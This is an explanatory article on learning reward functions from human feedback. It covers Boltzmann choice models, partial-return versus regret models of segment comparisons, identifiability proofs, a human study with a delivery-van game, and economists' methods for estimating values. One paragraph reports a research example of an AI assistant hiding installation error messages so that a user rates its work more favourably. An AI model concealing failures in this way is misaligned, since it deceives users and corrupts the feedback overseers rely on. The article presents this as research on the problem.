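# Learning rewards from human feedback when the feedback model depends on unknown values, advantages or beliefs

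## What does a model of human feedback ask the learner to know?

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner works out what a person wants from their feedback. The person may demonstrate a task, compare two recordings of a robot, praise or scold the robot, or switch it off. The learner uses this feedback to estimate a reward function, which gives each step of behaviour a number so that the total reflects how well the behaviour matches what the person wants. Further training then produces behaviour with a high total. Researchers took up this approach because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models such as ChatGPT.

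A learner observes feedback, such as a click, a route or a rating, but not the wants that produced it. To connect the two, it needs a feedback model, which is a formula for the probability of each possible piece of feedback given a reward function. The learner uses this formula to look for reward functions under which the observed feedback was likely. But many of these formulas also depend on quantities the learner isn't given, such as how much the person could still gain later or what the person expects to happen next.

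### Rewards, policies and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents it as a loop in which an agent acts, its environment changes, and the agent acts again. At each moment the environment is in some state $s$, and the agent picks an action $a$. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an example from *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), the state is the picture on the screen, the actions are the moves open to the player's character, and the reward is the score. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

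The agent aims to maximize its total reward over time. Some problems discount future rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. With $\gamma = 1$, the total is the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

Values summarise the future. $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Its values are the optimal value $V^*$ and the optimal action value $Q^*$, and two equations tie them together:

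$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\right], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over chance. The optimal advantage is the difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so it measures what a mistake costs. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, attach the reward function as a subscript to all these symbols. That is a useful habit, because a change in the reward changes every one of them.

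### From rewards to choices

Most feedback models treat feedback as a choice. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) apply this idea to many kinds of feedback. The learner's designer lists the options the person had and says which robot behaviour each option stands for. In a comparison, the options are the two recordings shown. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the choice is between the robot's planned course and a course that halts at that moment. A demonstrator chooses, implicitly, among everything they could have done. Nobody writes down that last set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may get it wrong and so infer a worse reward.

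People do not always pick the best option, so the formula has to leave room for error. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model. If option $c$ has the score $u_r(c)$ under reward function $r$, the person chooses it with probability

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, u_r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, u_r(c'))}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the higher-scoring option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost never err. With two options, the log-odds of picking the better one (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other's) equal $\beta$ times the difference in scores. At $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better option 73% of the time if it leads by one point, 88% if it leads by two, and 95% if it leads by three.

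Economists call this the multinomial logit model, and psychologists call it the Luce–Shepard choice rule. When there are only two options, it is the Bradley–Terry model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives it by assuming that a person sees each option's score with a random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the option whose score looks largest. Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming as little as possible about a person except that their choices fall, on average, a fixed distance short of the best. Neither derivation shows that people choose this way, and their answers also shift with fatigue, wording and the order of the questions.

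The learner must also be given $\beta$. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the choice probabilities as doubling $\beta$, so the learner cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with weak preferences or careless with strong ones. The *Survey* notes that estimating $\beta$ requires a calibration task whose rewards the experimenter already knows.

Given a feedback model, the likelihood of a reward function is the probability that the model gives to the observed feedback if that reward function is correct. If the observations are independent, their probabilities multiply. A learner can choose the reward function with the highest likelihood, or it can use Bayes' rule, multiplying the likelihood by a prior (how plausible each reward function was beforehand) to get a distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir argue for using a distribution in *Bayesian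 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), because quite different reward functions can often explain the same behaviour.

The right score $u_r$ depends on what the person is choosing between. If the options are complete courses of behaviour, the learner needs only to add up the rewards along each one. If they are single actions, the score must also include an estimate of the rewards that come later. Ramachandran and Amir use $Q^*$ as the score, so the person chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))$. Current work still uses both kinds of score. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) scores comparisons by total reward and demonstrated actions by action values.

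### A fork with one unknown reward

A small example shows what the second version involves. A person stands at a fork. If they stop, they receive 1 and the episode ends. If they go on, they receive nothing for that step and enter a room with two doors, one worth $x$ and the other worth 0. There is no discounting, and $\beta = 1$. The learner knows all of this except $x$. It sees the person reach the fork 100 times and go on 73 times.

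The odds of going on are 73 to 27, and the logarithm of that ratio is very nearly 1. At $\beta = 1$ the log-odds equal the difference in scores, so going on must be worth one point more than stopping. Stopping is worth 1, so going on is worth 2. Since the step itself gives no reward, the full 2 must come from the room. A person who takes the better door there gets $x$, so $x = 2$.

The learner's data all came from the fork, so it learned about the door only through the value of the room, $V^*(\text{room}) = \max(x, 0)$, without seeing anyone open a door. The room's value depends on $x$, which the learner is trying to find, and on what the person does once inside. If the person opens a door at random, they get $x/2$ on average, and the same 73 visits imply $x = 4$. If they are exactly as error-prone in the room as at the fork, they sometimes open the worthless door, and the estimate is about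 2.2.

Putting $Q^*$ into a Boltzmann model is slightly odd, then, because it describes a person who may err at this choice but will act optimally afterwards. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) instead uses the demonstrator's own action values, $Q^{\pi}$. This removes the oddity, but the learner now has to know how the demonstrator behaves everywhere else.

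The dependence on $x$ also means that the learner must plan before it can test a guess. To test $x = 3$, it works out the best behaviour under that guess, finds that the room is worth 3, and then predicts that the person goes on 88% of the time. This is easy with two doors, but in a larger environment each guess poses a full planning problem, which Ramachandran and Amir call "an expensive operation". Chan and van der Schaar point out that when only deep neural networks can do the planning, one solution may take hours and the search may need thousands of solutions. A separate literature covers methods for reducing this computation.

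A person could instead rate each step with a number equal to its reward. They would give 1 for stopping, 0 for going on and $x$ for opening the good door, so the learner would observe the rewards directly. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) calls this reward feedback, $f(s,a) = R(s,a)$, and notes that it is convenient because the trainer need not think about future rewards. But the ratings are odd, because a trainer who knows that the room holds a prize of 2 must still score "stop" above "go on". The paper cites behavioural evidence that human trainers do not typically give this kind of feedback.

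A learner also can't avoid the problem by treating choices as if they depended only on immediate reward. If it scores the two actions at the fork this way, it predicts that the person will go on 27% of the time, whatever the value of $x$. The likelihood then doesn't depend on $x$, and no value of $x$ fits the data.

### Values, standards and beliefs

The inputs a learner must supply besides the reward are of three kinds: optimal values and advantages, the standard of comparison, and the rater's beliefs.

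The fork required optimal values, but optimal advantages can often replace them. Within a single state the learner can use either, because $V^*(s)$ shifts every option's score by the same amount and cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. The choice matters when a person compares segments, which are short stretches of states and actions that may start in different places. Knox and colleagues propose that people then judge by summed optimal advantages (their regret model), and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a model of this family to language-model training. The *Survey* notes the drawback that the score depends on an unknown optimal policy.

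Praise depends on the standard a teacher has in mind. A music teacher may applaud a beginner for a performance that would be disappointing from an advanced student. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people treat a learning program the same way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to cross a grid, rating each step on a slider from −50 to 50. For two rounds the dog followed a script that made it look bad, alright or good at the task. In the third round every dog took the same middling route. Its first step received an average rating of +9.8 from people who had watched the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had watched the good one. A feedback model containing only the task and the action could not have predicted this change of sign, because the step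 was identical each time.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as the advantage over the learner's current policy, $A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) mixes the two standards and scores an action by $Q^\pi - V^*$, where $\pi$ is the behaviour policy, which produced the behaviour being judged. The fork shows how much these scores can differ. Suppose $x = 2$ and the person watches a learner that always goes on and then opens the worthless door.

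| Action at the fork | Optimal advantage, $Q^* - V^*$ | Advantage over the watched policy, $Q^\pi - V^\pi$ | Watched policy against the optimum, $Q^\pi - V^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Go on | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Continuing is the better move according to the optimal advantage but the worse one according to either of the other scores, because this particular learner will waste the opportunity. Cho and colleagues argue that in such cases, a learner that treats all recorded behaviour as the product of an optimal policy will mistake differences between policies for chance in the environment.

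Beliefs matter because people judge options by how they think the world works. Suppose the person at the fork wrongly thinks that the good door jams half the time. The room is then worth only $x/2$ to them, so 73 visits out of 100 mean that $x = 4$. A learner that assumes their beliefs are correct will still infer that $x = 2$. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give an example in which the learner infers a reward in the wrong place. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, but prefers a step to the left because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around. A learner that knows the grid has an edge, and assumes that the person knows it too, concludes that something valuable lies on the left.

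Raters can also be mistaken about what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from a user who sees only the resulting log. The paper keeps the Boltzmann formula but replaces the true return with an expected return, averaged over everything the user thinks may have happened given that log. To recover the reward from such ratings, the learner needs to know how probable the user thought a failed installation was when the log showed no errors.

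## When people compare two stretches of behaviour, what are they comparing?

A rater who has seen everything correctly still has to decide what makes one stretch of behaviour better than another. Most research on comparisons assumes that raters add up the rewards inside each stretch. Knox and colleagues think that raters instead judge how good the decisions were, so the score depends on the unknown optimal values.

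### Two ways to score a segment

Suppose that a segment $\sigma$ starts in state $s_0$, runs through $n$ actions and ends in state $s_n$, and that the agent receives the reward $r_t$ at step $t$. The sum of these rewards, written $\Sigma_\sigma r$, is the segment's partial return. The partial-return model puts this sum into the Boltzmann formula for two options:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta\,[\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r]\big).$$

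Here $\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2$ means that the rater prefers the first segment, and $\text{logistic}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Robotics researchers and the developers of ChatGPT have used this model. It takes little computation, because the learner can test a guessed reward function by simple addition.

Knox and colleagues use two clips of a car to show what partial return leaves out. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The scrape carries a penalty, while the crash happens after its clip ends, so the first clip has the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the second.

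Their alternative score is the segment's regret. If every action has a certain result and there is no discounting, the formula is

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big[\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n)\big].$$

The first term is the most reward the agent could have collected from where it started. The bracket is the most it can still finish with after making these moves, which is the reward it has already collected plus the most it can collect from where it is now. The difference is how much the moves have reduced the best total it can reach.

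*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in a grid where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments of two steps each have a partial return of −2, but one has a regret of 4 and the other a regret of 0. This happens if, for example, both segments start five steps from the goal, so that $V^*(s_0) = -5$. An agent that walks towards the goal receives −2 and has three steps left, for a total of −5 and a regret of 0. An agent that walks away also receives −2 but then needs seven more steps, for a total of −9 and a regret of 4. At $\beta = 1$, the partial-return model gives each segment a 50% chance of being the rater's choice, while the regret model gives the segment that approaches the goal about a 98% chance. The two models also differ in chess, Go and soccer, where the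 reward stays constant until the end.

Chance complicates the formula, because a bad decision can turn out well. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins ends up with far more than $V^*(s_0)$, so their $\text{regret}_d$ is negative. Knox and colleagues therefore replace what actually followed each action with what the agent could expect when it acted:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

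A winning ticket and a losing ticket now have the same regret, and a segment of optimal actions has a regret of 0 however badly it ends. The regret model uses this score with the sign reversed, since less regret is better:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta\,[\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)]\big).$$

Some raters may still care how things turned out. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats the luck-sensitive version of regret as a separate model. It scores a stretch of behaviour by the change in expected return, $[\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n)] - V^*(s_0)$, which is $\text{regret}_d$ with the sign reversed. Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return also adds a value for the final state to the partial return, but that value comes from the person's expectations instead of an optimal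 policy.

Partial return and regret make the same predictions when two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The optimal values of the starting states cancel, and no reward remains after the end. Optimal values matter because raters usually watch short clips, which can end before the task does.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Suppose raters judge by one of these scores, and the learner can collect unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments of some fixed length. Knox and colleagues call a feedback model identifiable if the best-fitting reward function must then have the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable.

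The proof uses the fact that regret can't be negative. With unlimited data, the fitted reward function has to reproduce the true choice probabilities exactly. These show which segment of every pair has less regret, so the learner can rank all the segments. The segments tied for lowest regret have a regret of 0, so they contain only optimal actions. Every optimal action appears in at least one of them, since an agent can take that action and then continue optimally. These segments therefore identify the optimal actions in every state, which determine the optimal policies. The true and fitted reward functions produce the same ranking, so they have the same optimal policies.

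This argument doesn't depend on the exact Boltzmann formula. It works as long as raters choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly on ties, so it also covers raters who never make a mistake. It also works when the learner isn't given the discount factor.

The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because raters who rank segments by regret already know the best action in every state, and the learner infers those actions from their answers. The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the raters made their comparisons, so the learned reward function may have the wrong optimal policies in other environments.

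Partial return has no such guarantee, even when raters follow it perfectly. Knox and colleagues show this with an agent that can either play safe and receive 0, or gamble and receive a prize or −10 with equal probability. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5, so the agent should play safe. The three possible one-step segments have the following scores, each given for a prize of 11 and then for a prize of 9.

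| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 11 / 9 | 10.5 / 9 | 0 / −0.5 |
| Play safe | 0 / 0 | −0.5 / 0 | −0.5 / 0 |
| Gamble and lose | −10 / −10 | −10.5 / −10 | 0 / −0.5 |

A rater who compares partial returns and makes no mistakes ranks winning first, safety second and losing last, whatever the prize, so the learner can't work out from their answers whether to gamble. The same is true if the rater compares changes in expected return. If the rater compares optimal advantages, the ranking depends on the prize. They rank the gamble, whether won or lost, above safety when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9.

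The failure doesn't depend on chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room at once for a reward of −10, or take a route of two steps with equal rewards. If each step gives −4, the route totals −8 and is the better choice. If each step gives −6, it totals −12 and is the worse one. In both cases, a rater who compares single steps prefers a step on the route to the immediate exit, so the learner can't tell the two cases apart. Knox and colleagues show how to construct such a task for segments of any fixed length.

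If raters compare partial returns, their errors can help the learner tell apart rewards that would otherwise lead to the same choices, because in the Boltzmann model the error rate depends on the size of the difference in partial return. But the learner may need an enormous amount of data. At $\beta = 1$, a rater comparing winning with playing safe will wrongly choose safety about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. The learner would have to distinguish these two rates and assume that people's mistakes follow the formula exactly. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise "an undesirable crutch".

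They also simulated gambles in small grids, giving each learner 3,000 comparisons from artificial raters who followed the model that the learner assumed. The learner that assumed regret found a near-optimal policy every time. The learner that assumed partial return, when its raters were noisy, succeeded in all ten grids for three of the four pairs of prizes, but failed in all ten when the gamble paid either 1,000 or −50.

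### Constant shifts and single steps

In tasks that can end early, comparisons based on partial return may not determine the best behaviour, even when choices are noisy. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the partial return of every $n$-step segment by $nc$. When two segments have equal length, the increases cancel and the choice probabilities stay the same, but the best behaviour may change. In the grid where each step has a reward of $-1$, adding 2 to every reward makes it $+1$, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Regret avoids the problem because the optimal values in its formula change along with the rewards.

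Knox and colleagues partly fix this by including segments that end early, padding them with empty steps, and setting the reward for those steps to 0. In a comparison between three real steps and one real step followed by two empty ones, the shift adds $3c$ to one side and only $c$ to the other, so it no longer cancels. This fix assumes that raters treat the time after the end as worth nothing, which may be false if, for example, finishing early frees a robot for another job. Other researchers normalise the learned rewards or make every episode last equally long. Knox and colleagues object that these fixes also make assumptions about what people want, which researchers rarely discuss.

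Comparisons of single steps also can't reveal the discount factor. The first reward in a segment is never discounted, so a one-step segment has the same partial return under every discount factor. Suppose one-step comparisons have revealed every reward in the fork described earlier, where the good door is worth 2. Going on is worth 1.8 if $\gamma = 0.9$, which is better than stopping, but only 0.8 if $\gamma = 0.4$, which is worse. The comparisons are consistent with both values of $\gamma$, so they don't settle whether to go on. A designer can assume a value for $\gamma$, but Knox and colleagues point to research in psychology and economics showing that people don't usually discount by a constant factor per step.

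Developers of language models have mostly used one-step segments, treating a whole reply as a single action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that the feedback models differ little in this setting. The choice of feedback model matters more for robots and for AI systems that carry out long tasks.

### How people judged a delivery van

To find out how people actually compare segments, which proofs about ideal raters can't show, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either one ends the episode. Each move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A coin on the square adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1.

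Workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk learned these rules, expressed as sums of money, and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers collected data from 143 people but excluded 58 who did badly in a quiz about the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

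The researchers then gave each feedback model the true reward function, fitted its scale to part of the data, and tested how well it predicted the remaining answers. They measured this with the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each actual answer. A lower loss is better. The last column below converts the losses back into probabilities.

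| Feedback model | Test loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, although neither model predicted them well. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap between the models may be smaller for ordinary clips.

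A further test isolated the role of the values by holding the difference in partial return constant. People still tended to favour the segment in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, so they were responding to something that partial return leaves out.

In the model with separate weights, when the weight on partial return was set to 1, the weight on the end value was 0.94 and the weight on the start value was −0.53. The regret model requires 1 and −1, and the partial-return model requires 0 and 0. These raters gave the end value almost as much weight as the regret model requires, but gave the start value only about half as much. This may be because raters can judge the end value by picturing how the route they just watched would continue, whereas to judge the start value they have to imagine a route the van didn't take.

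Assuming regret also led to better policies when data was scarce. The researchers divided the comparisons into batches, learned a reward function from each batch, computed its best policy and scored that policy with the true rewards. To reduce the computation that regret requires, they approximated the optimal values with successor features, which reuse the results of earlier planning. They scaled the scores so that random driving gets 0 and optimal driving gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. Both models always produced near-optimal policies with batches of about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with batches of about 18 to 90.

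The partial-return model did this well only because the researchers later collected extra comparisons for it, including some with segments that ended early. When they removed those segments, the partial-return model's policy scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999. So the constant-shift problem can ruin a policy learned from real people's answers.

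Simulations on 100 random grids gave a more mixed result. When each learner received 3,000 comparisons that fitted its own assumption, both produced near-optimal policies in 88 grids. Only the regret learner succeeded in another eight, and only the partial-return learner in another three. When the researchers gave each learner comparisons that fitted the other assumption, the learner that wrongly assumed regret did worse than the one that wrongly assumed partial return. Knox and colleagues don't find this worrying, because the people in their study did not seem to follow partial return.

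### Raters who don't know the best move

Participants in the delivery study were taught the reward function before they compared any segments, because the researchers needed a known reward function to calculate each segment's true regret and score the learned policies. The study therefore shows how people turn a known objective into comparisons, but it doesn't show whether they do the same with their own, perhaps vaguer, wishes.

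The teaching may also have favoured the regret model. Participants were told to maximise the van's earnings, and they had already driven on the map they later judged. Both could have led them to think about the rest of the journey, as the regret model predicts. The filters also removed almost two thirds of the participants, mostly because they understood the rules poorly. Raters in real projects may include many such people.

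The main objection to the regret model is that it requires raters to know what the best possible behaviour would have been. *SP3O* (2026), which presents a method for learning from comparisons without a reward model, assumes only that raters can work out from the segments where the policy they are watching is likely to lead. Someone watching a clumsy robot approach a door would judge whether that robot will get through, without having to know how an ideal robot would do it.

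*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a related difficulty for Boltzmann models of action choice. These models are meant to describe fallible people, but a person would need perfect estimates of the action values to follow one perfectly.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model "implicitly assumes humans can identify optimal and suboptimal segments when they see them", and they expect this to hold less well where raters lack expertise. They designed the delivery task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. Regret still predicted the answers better, which suggests that rough estimates can be enough. But a small grid with six simple rules is an easy test. A novice watching two stretches of a grandmaster's chess game may not know which moves were mistakes.

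For language models, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* defends regret by arguing that raters look ahead and compare each reply with alternatives they imagine. This is plausible, but the objection remains because the regret formula uses the best possible reply, which may be much better than the best one a rater can imagine.

### Later groups of raters

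More recently, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mainly tested whether training and a change of wording can bring raters closer to a chosen feedback model. They simply asked their control groups "Which path do you prefer?", which repeats much of the original test. It isn't an independent replication, because all the researchers had also worked on the delivery study. The table gives the share of the control groups' answers that each model predicts correctly if it always picks the segment with the better score.

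| Control group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery task, 10 people | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Delivery task, another 9 people | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| Spaceship task with different rewards, 10 people | 60.0% | 72.9% |

The regret model did better in each group, including the one that judged a new task. While learning the delivery game, these participants saw the van's score so far, which is its partial return. If that had any influence, it should have favoured the partial-return model.

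The groups are small, and the comparisons test only part of the regret model, because both segments in each pair began on the same square and the start value cancelled out. The results support the idea that raters look ahead from the end of a segment, but they can't show whether raters allow for a good or bad starting position, which is where the original participants departed most from the regret model.

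A larger control group of 42 people did compare segments with different starting squares. Regret predicted 55.9% of their answers and partial return 48.6%, a narrower gap. This may not be new evidence, because the two papers' data may overlap. The group came from Mechanical Turk and followed the original procedure, and both papers report the same failure to show participants a consent form.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had one further control group judge segments in which luck played a part. They added tunnels to the delivery grid that each sent the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel was a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, but either decision could turn out well or badly. Regret predicted 65.9% of the answers, and change in expected return predicted 67.8%. The group had only ten people, so this difference is too small to show whether raters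 forgive a good decision that ends badly.

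## How can a learner estimate optimal values before it knows the reward?

The regret model assumes that people judge a segment by how much the agent could have achieved, and the usual model of demonstrations assumes that they choose an action by how much they can still achieve after taking it. Both quantities depend on the reward function, which the learner is trying to find. Economists and computer scientists separately developed ways around this problem, mostly for demonstrations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews both traditions and shows that their equations are very similar.

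### A planning problem for every guess

Suppose the learner has watched a person take actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_n$. If people choose actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*)$, the likelihood of a reward function $r$ is

$$L(r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_r(s_i,a_i))}{\sum_{a}\exp(\beta\, Q^*_r(s_i,a))}.$$

The formula is easy to evaluate once the learner has $Q^*_r$, but finding $Q^*_r$ requires solving the optimality equations for every state at once, including states the person never visited. The simplest method, value iteration, starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly replaces each one with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. One sweep through the states takes about $|A||S|^2$ operations, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. Each sweep multiplies the error by at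 most $\gamma$, so convergence can be slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With 100 states, four actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the learner needs about 460 sweeps, or 18 million operations, for each reward it tests to be sure of cutting the error to a hundredth of its initial size.

Policy iteration needs far fewer rounds, but each round solves a system of $|S|$ equations, which can take on the order of $|S|^3$ operations. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe a state. Six quantities with ten possible levels each give a million states.

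Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method takes a random walk over reward functions and plans at each step. According to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024), the learner proposes a new reward function, plans with it to find $Q^*$, and multiplies the likelihood by the prior. It compares this product with the current reward function's product to get the probability of moving to the new function. After many steps, the reward functions visited form a sample from the posterior distribution. The original method assumes a finite set of states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

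The economist John Rust had proposed a similar scheme in 1987, called the nested fixed-point algorithm. An outer loop adjusts the parameters of the reward function to raise the likelihood. For each setting it tries, an inner loop updates the values until they stop changing, which means they have reached a fixed point. The algorithm produces one best-fitting reward function instead of a distribution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls this "the right thing to do, statistically", but warns that the inner loop requires too much computation as the number of state variables grows. Using the gradient to raise the likelihood efficiently adds more computation, because the gradient depends on further fixed points, as *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) points out.

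The learner could instead adjust the rewards and values together, requiring only that they satisfy the optimality equations by the end. Su and Judd proposed this in 2012 and reported that it was much faster than Rust's algorithm. Rawat and Rust attribute the difference to a slow method in the inner loop, and say that the two approaches take roughly the same time when the inner loop uses a faster method. Rust has an interest in that comparison because one of the algorithms is his. But Rawat and Rust also cite estimators from 2026, by Oğuz and Bray, that avoid the inner loop and reportedly run up to a thousand times faster.

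This planning requires the probability of each next state. Economists usually estimate these probabilities from data and assume that the person's beliefs match them. Any error in the estimates carries over into the values.

### What the planner assumes about the person

Rust's inner loop doesn't compute $V^*$ exactly. In his model people don't make mistakes. Each time they choose, every action has some extra appeal that they can see and the observer can't, such as a driver's wish to avoid a road they are tired of. If this appeal follows a Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula, and the value of a state is

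$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a)).$$

This is called a soft maximum. It is larger than the highest $Q(s,a)$ because a person who can see which action appeals to them before choosing benefits from having more than one option. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the ordinary maximum.

Such assumptions change the reward estimate in the fork example from the start. The person went on in 73 of 100 visits, so at $\beta = 1$ the room must be worth 2. If the room's value is a soft maximum, then $\log(e^x + e^0) = 2$, and $x = \log(e^2 - 1)$, or about 1.85. The earlier estimate was 2.2, which assumed that the person makes real mistakes in the room, with the same $\beta$ as at the fork. Both estimates use the Boltzmann formula for the doors, but the earlier one treats opening the worthless door as a mistake that loses reward, while the soft maximum assumes the person had a hidden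 reason for opening it and so counts no loss.

| What the learner assumes about the person in the room | $\beta$ | Inferred $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens the better door | 1 | 2 |
| Opens a door at random | 1 | 4 |
| Makes mistakes, with the same $\beta$ as at the fork | 1 | 2.2 |
| Has hidden reasons (soft maximum) | 1 | 1.85 |
| Always opens the better door | 2 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the log-odds are 1, which is twice the difference in scores, so going on is worth only half a point more than stopping. Doubling $\beta$ halves this difference but not $x$, because the learner already knows that stopping is worth 1.

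Going on is the best choice at this fork in every row. The differences matter when the learner uses its estimate elsewhere. If stopping at a later fork gives a reward of 3, a learner that inferred $x = 4$ will still go on, while the others will stop. If the door is really worth 2, the first learner loses a point each time it goes on. Watching the person inside the room would help, but telling hidden reasons from mistakes could take hundreds of visits, because the person would open the good door 86% of the time under one explanation and 90% under the other.

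People also fail because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants a blue gem behind locked doors and spends their only key on the nearest door, not realising that they needed to collect two more keys first. A model that allows only for random slips in otherwise optimal behaviour describes this poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume that a person does a limited amount of searching for a plan, follows the partial plan they have found, and then searches again.

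This also reduces computation, because the learner doesn't have to solve the whole task for every goal in advance. It keeps a collection of possible goals and partial plans, and extends a plan only when the person's actions reach its end. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this often took orders of magnitude less computation than a Bayesian method of the older kind. However, the learner still has to assume a search procedure, and people may search differently.

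### Reading values from choice frequencies

Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid repeated planning in 1993. Their method starts by estimating how often people choose each action in each state, without asking why. In Rust's model these probabilities, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, reveal differences in value:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')].$$

The calculation at the fork already used this relation. Hotz and Miller also used the frequencies to describe the person's future behaviour. The learner can then work out what a state is worth to someone who behaves as people were observed to, without searching for the best behaviour.

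Suppose the observer follows the person into the room on all 73 occasions and sees them open the good door 63 times, or 86% of the time. The room's average reward is then $0.86x$. In Rust's model the person also gains from their hidden reasons. This gain depends only on the choice probabilities and equals $-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is 0.40 here. The room is therefore worth $0.86x + 0.40$. Setting this equal to 2 gives $x = 1.85$, as before, but now the learner only has to solve a linear equation.

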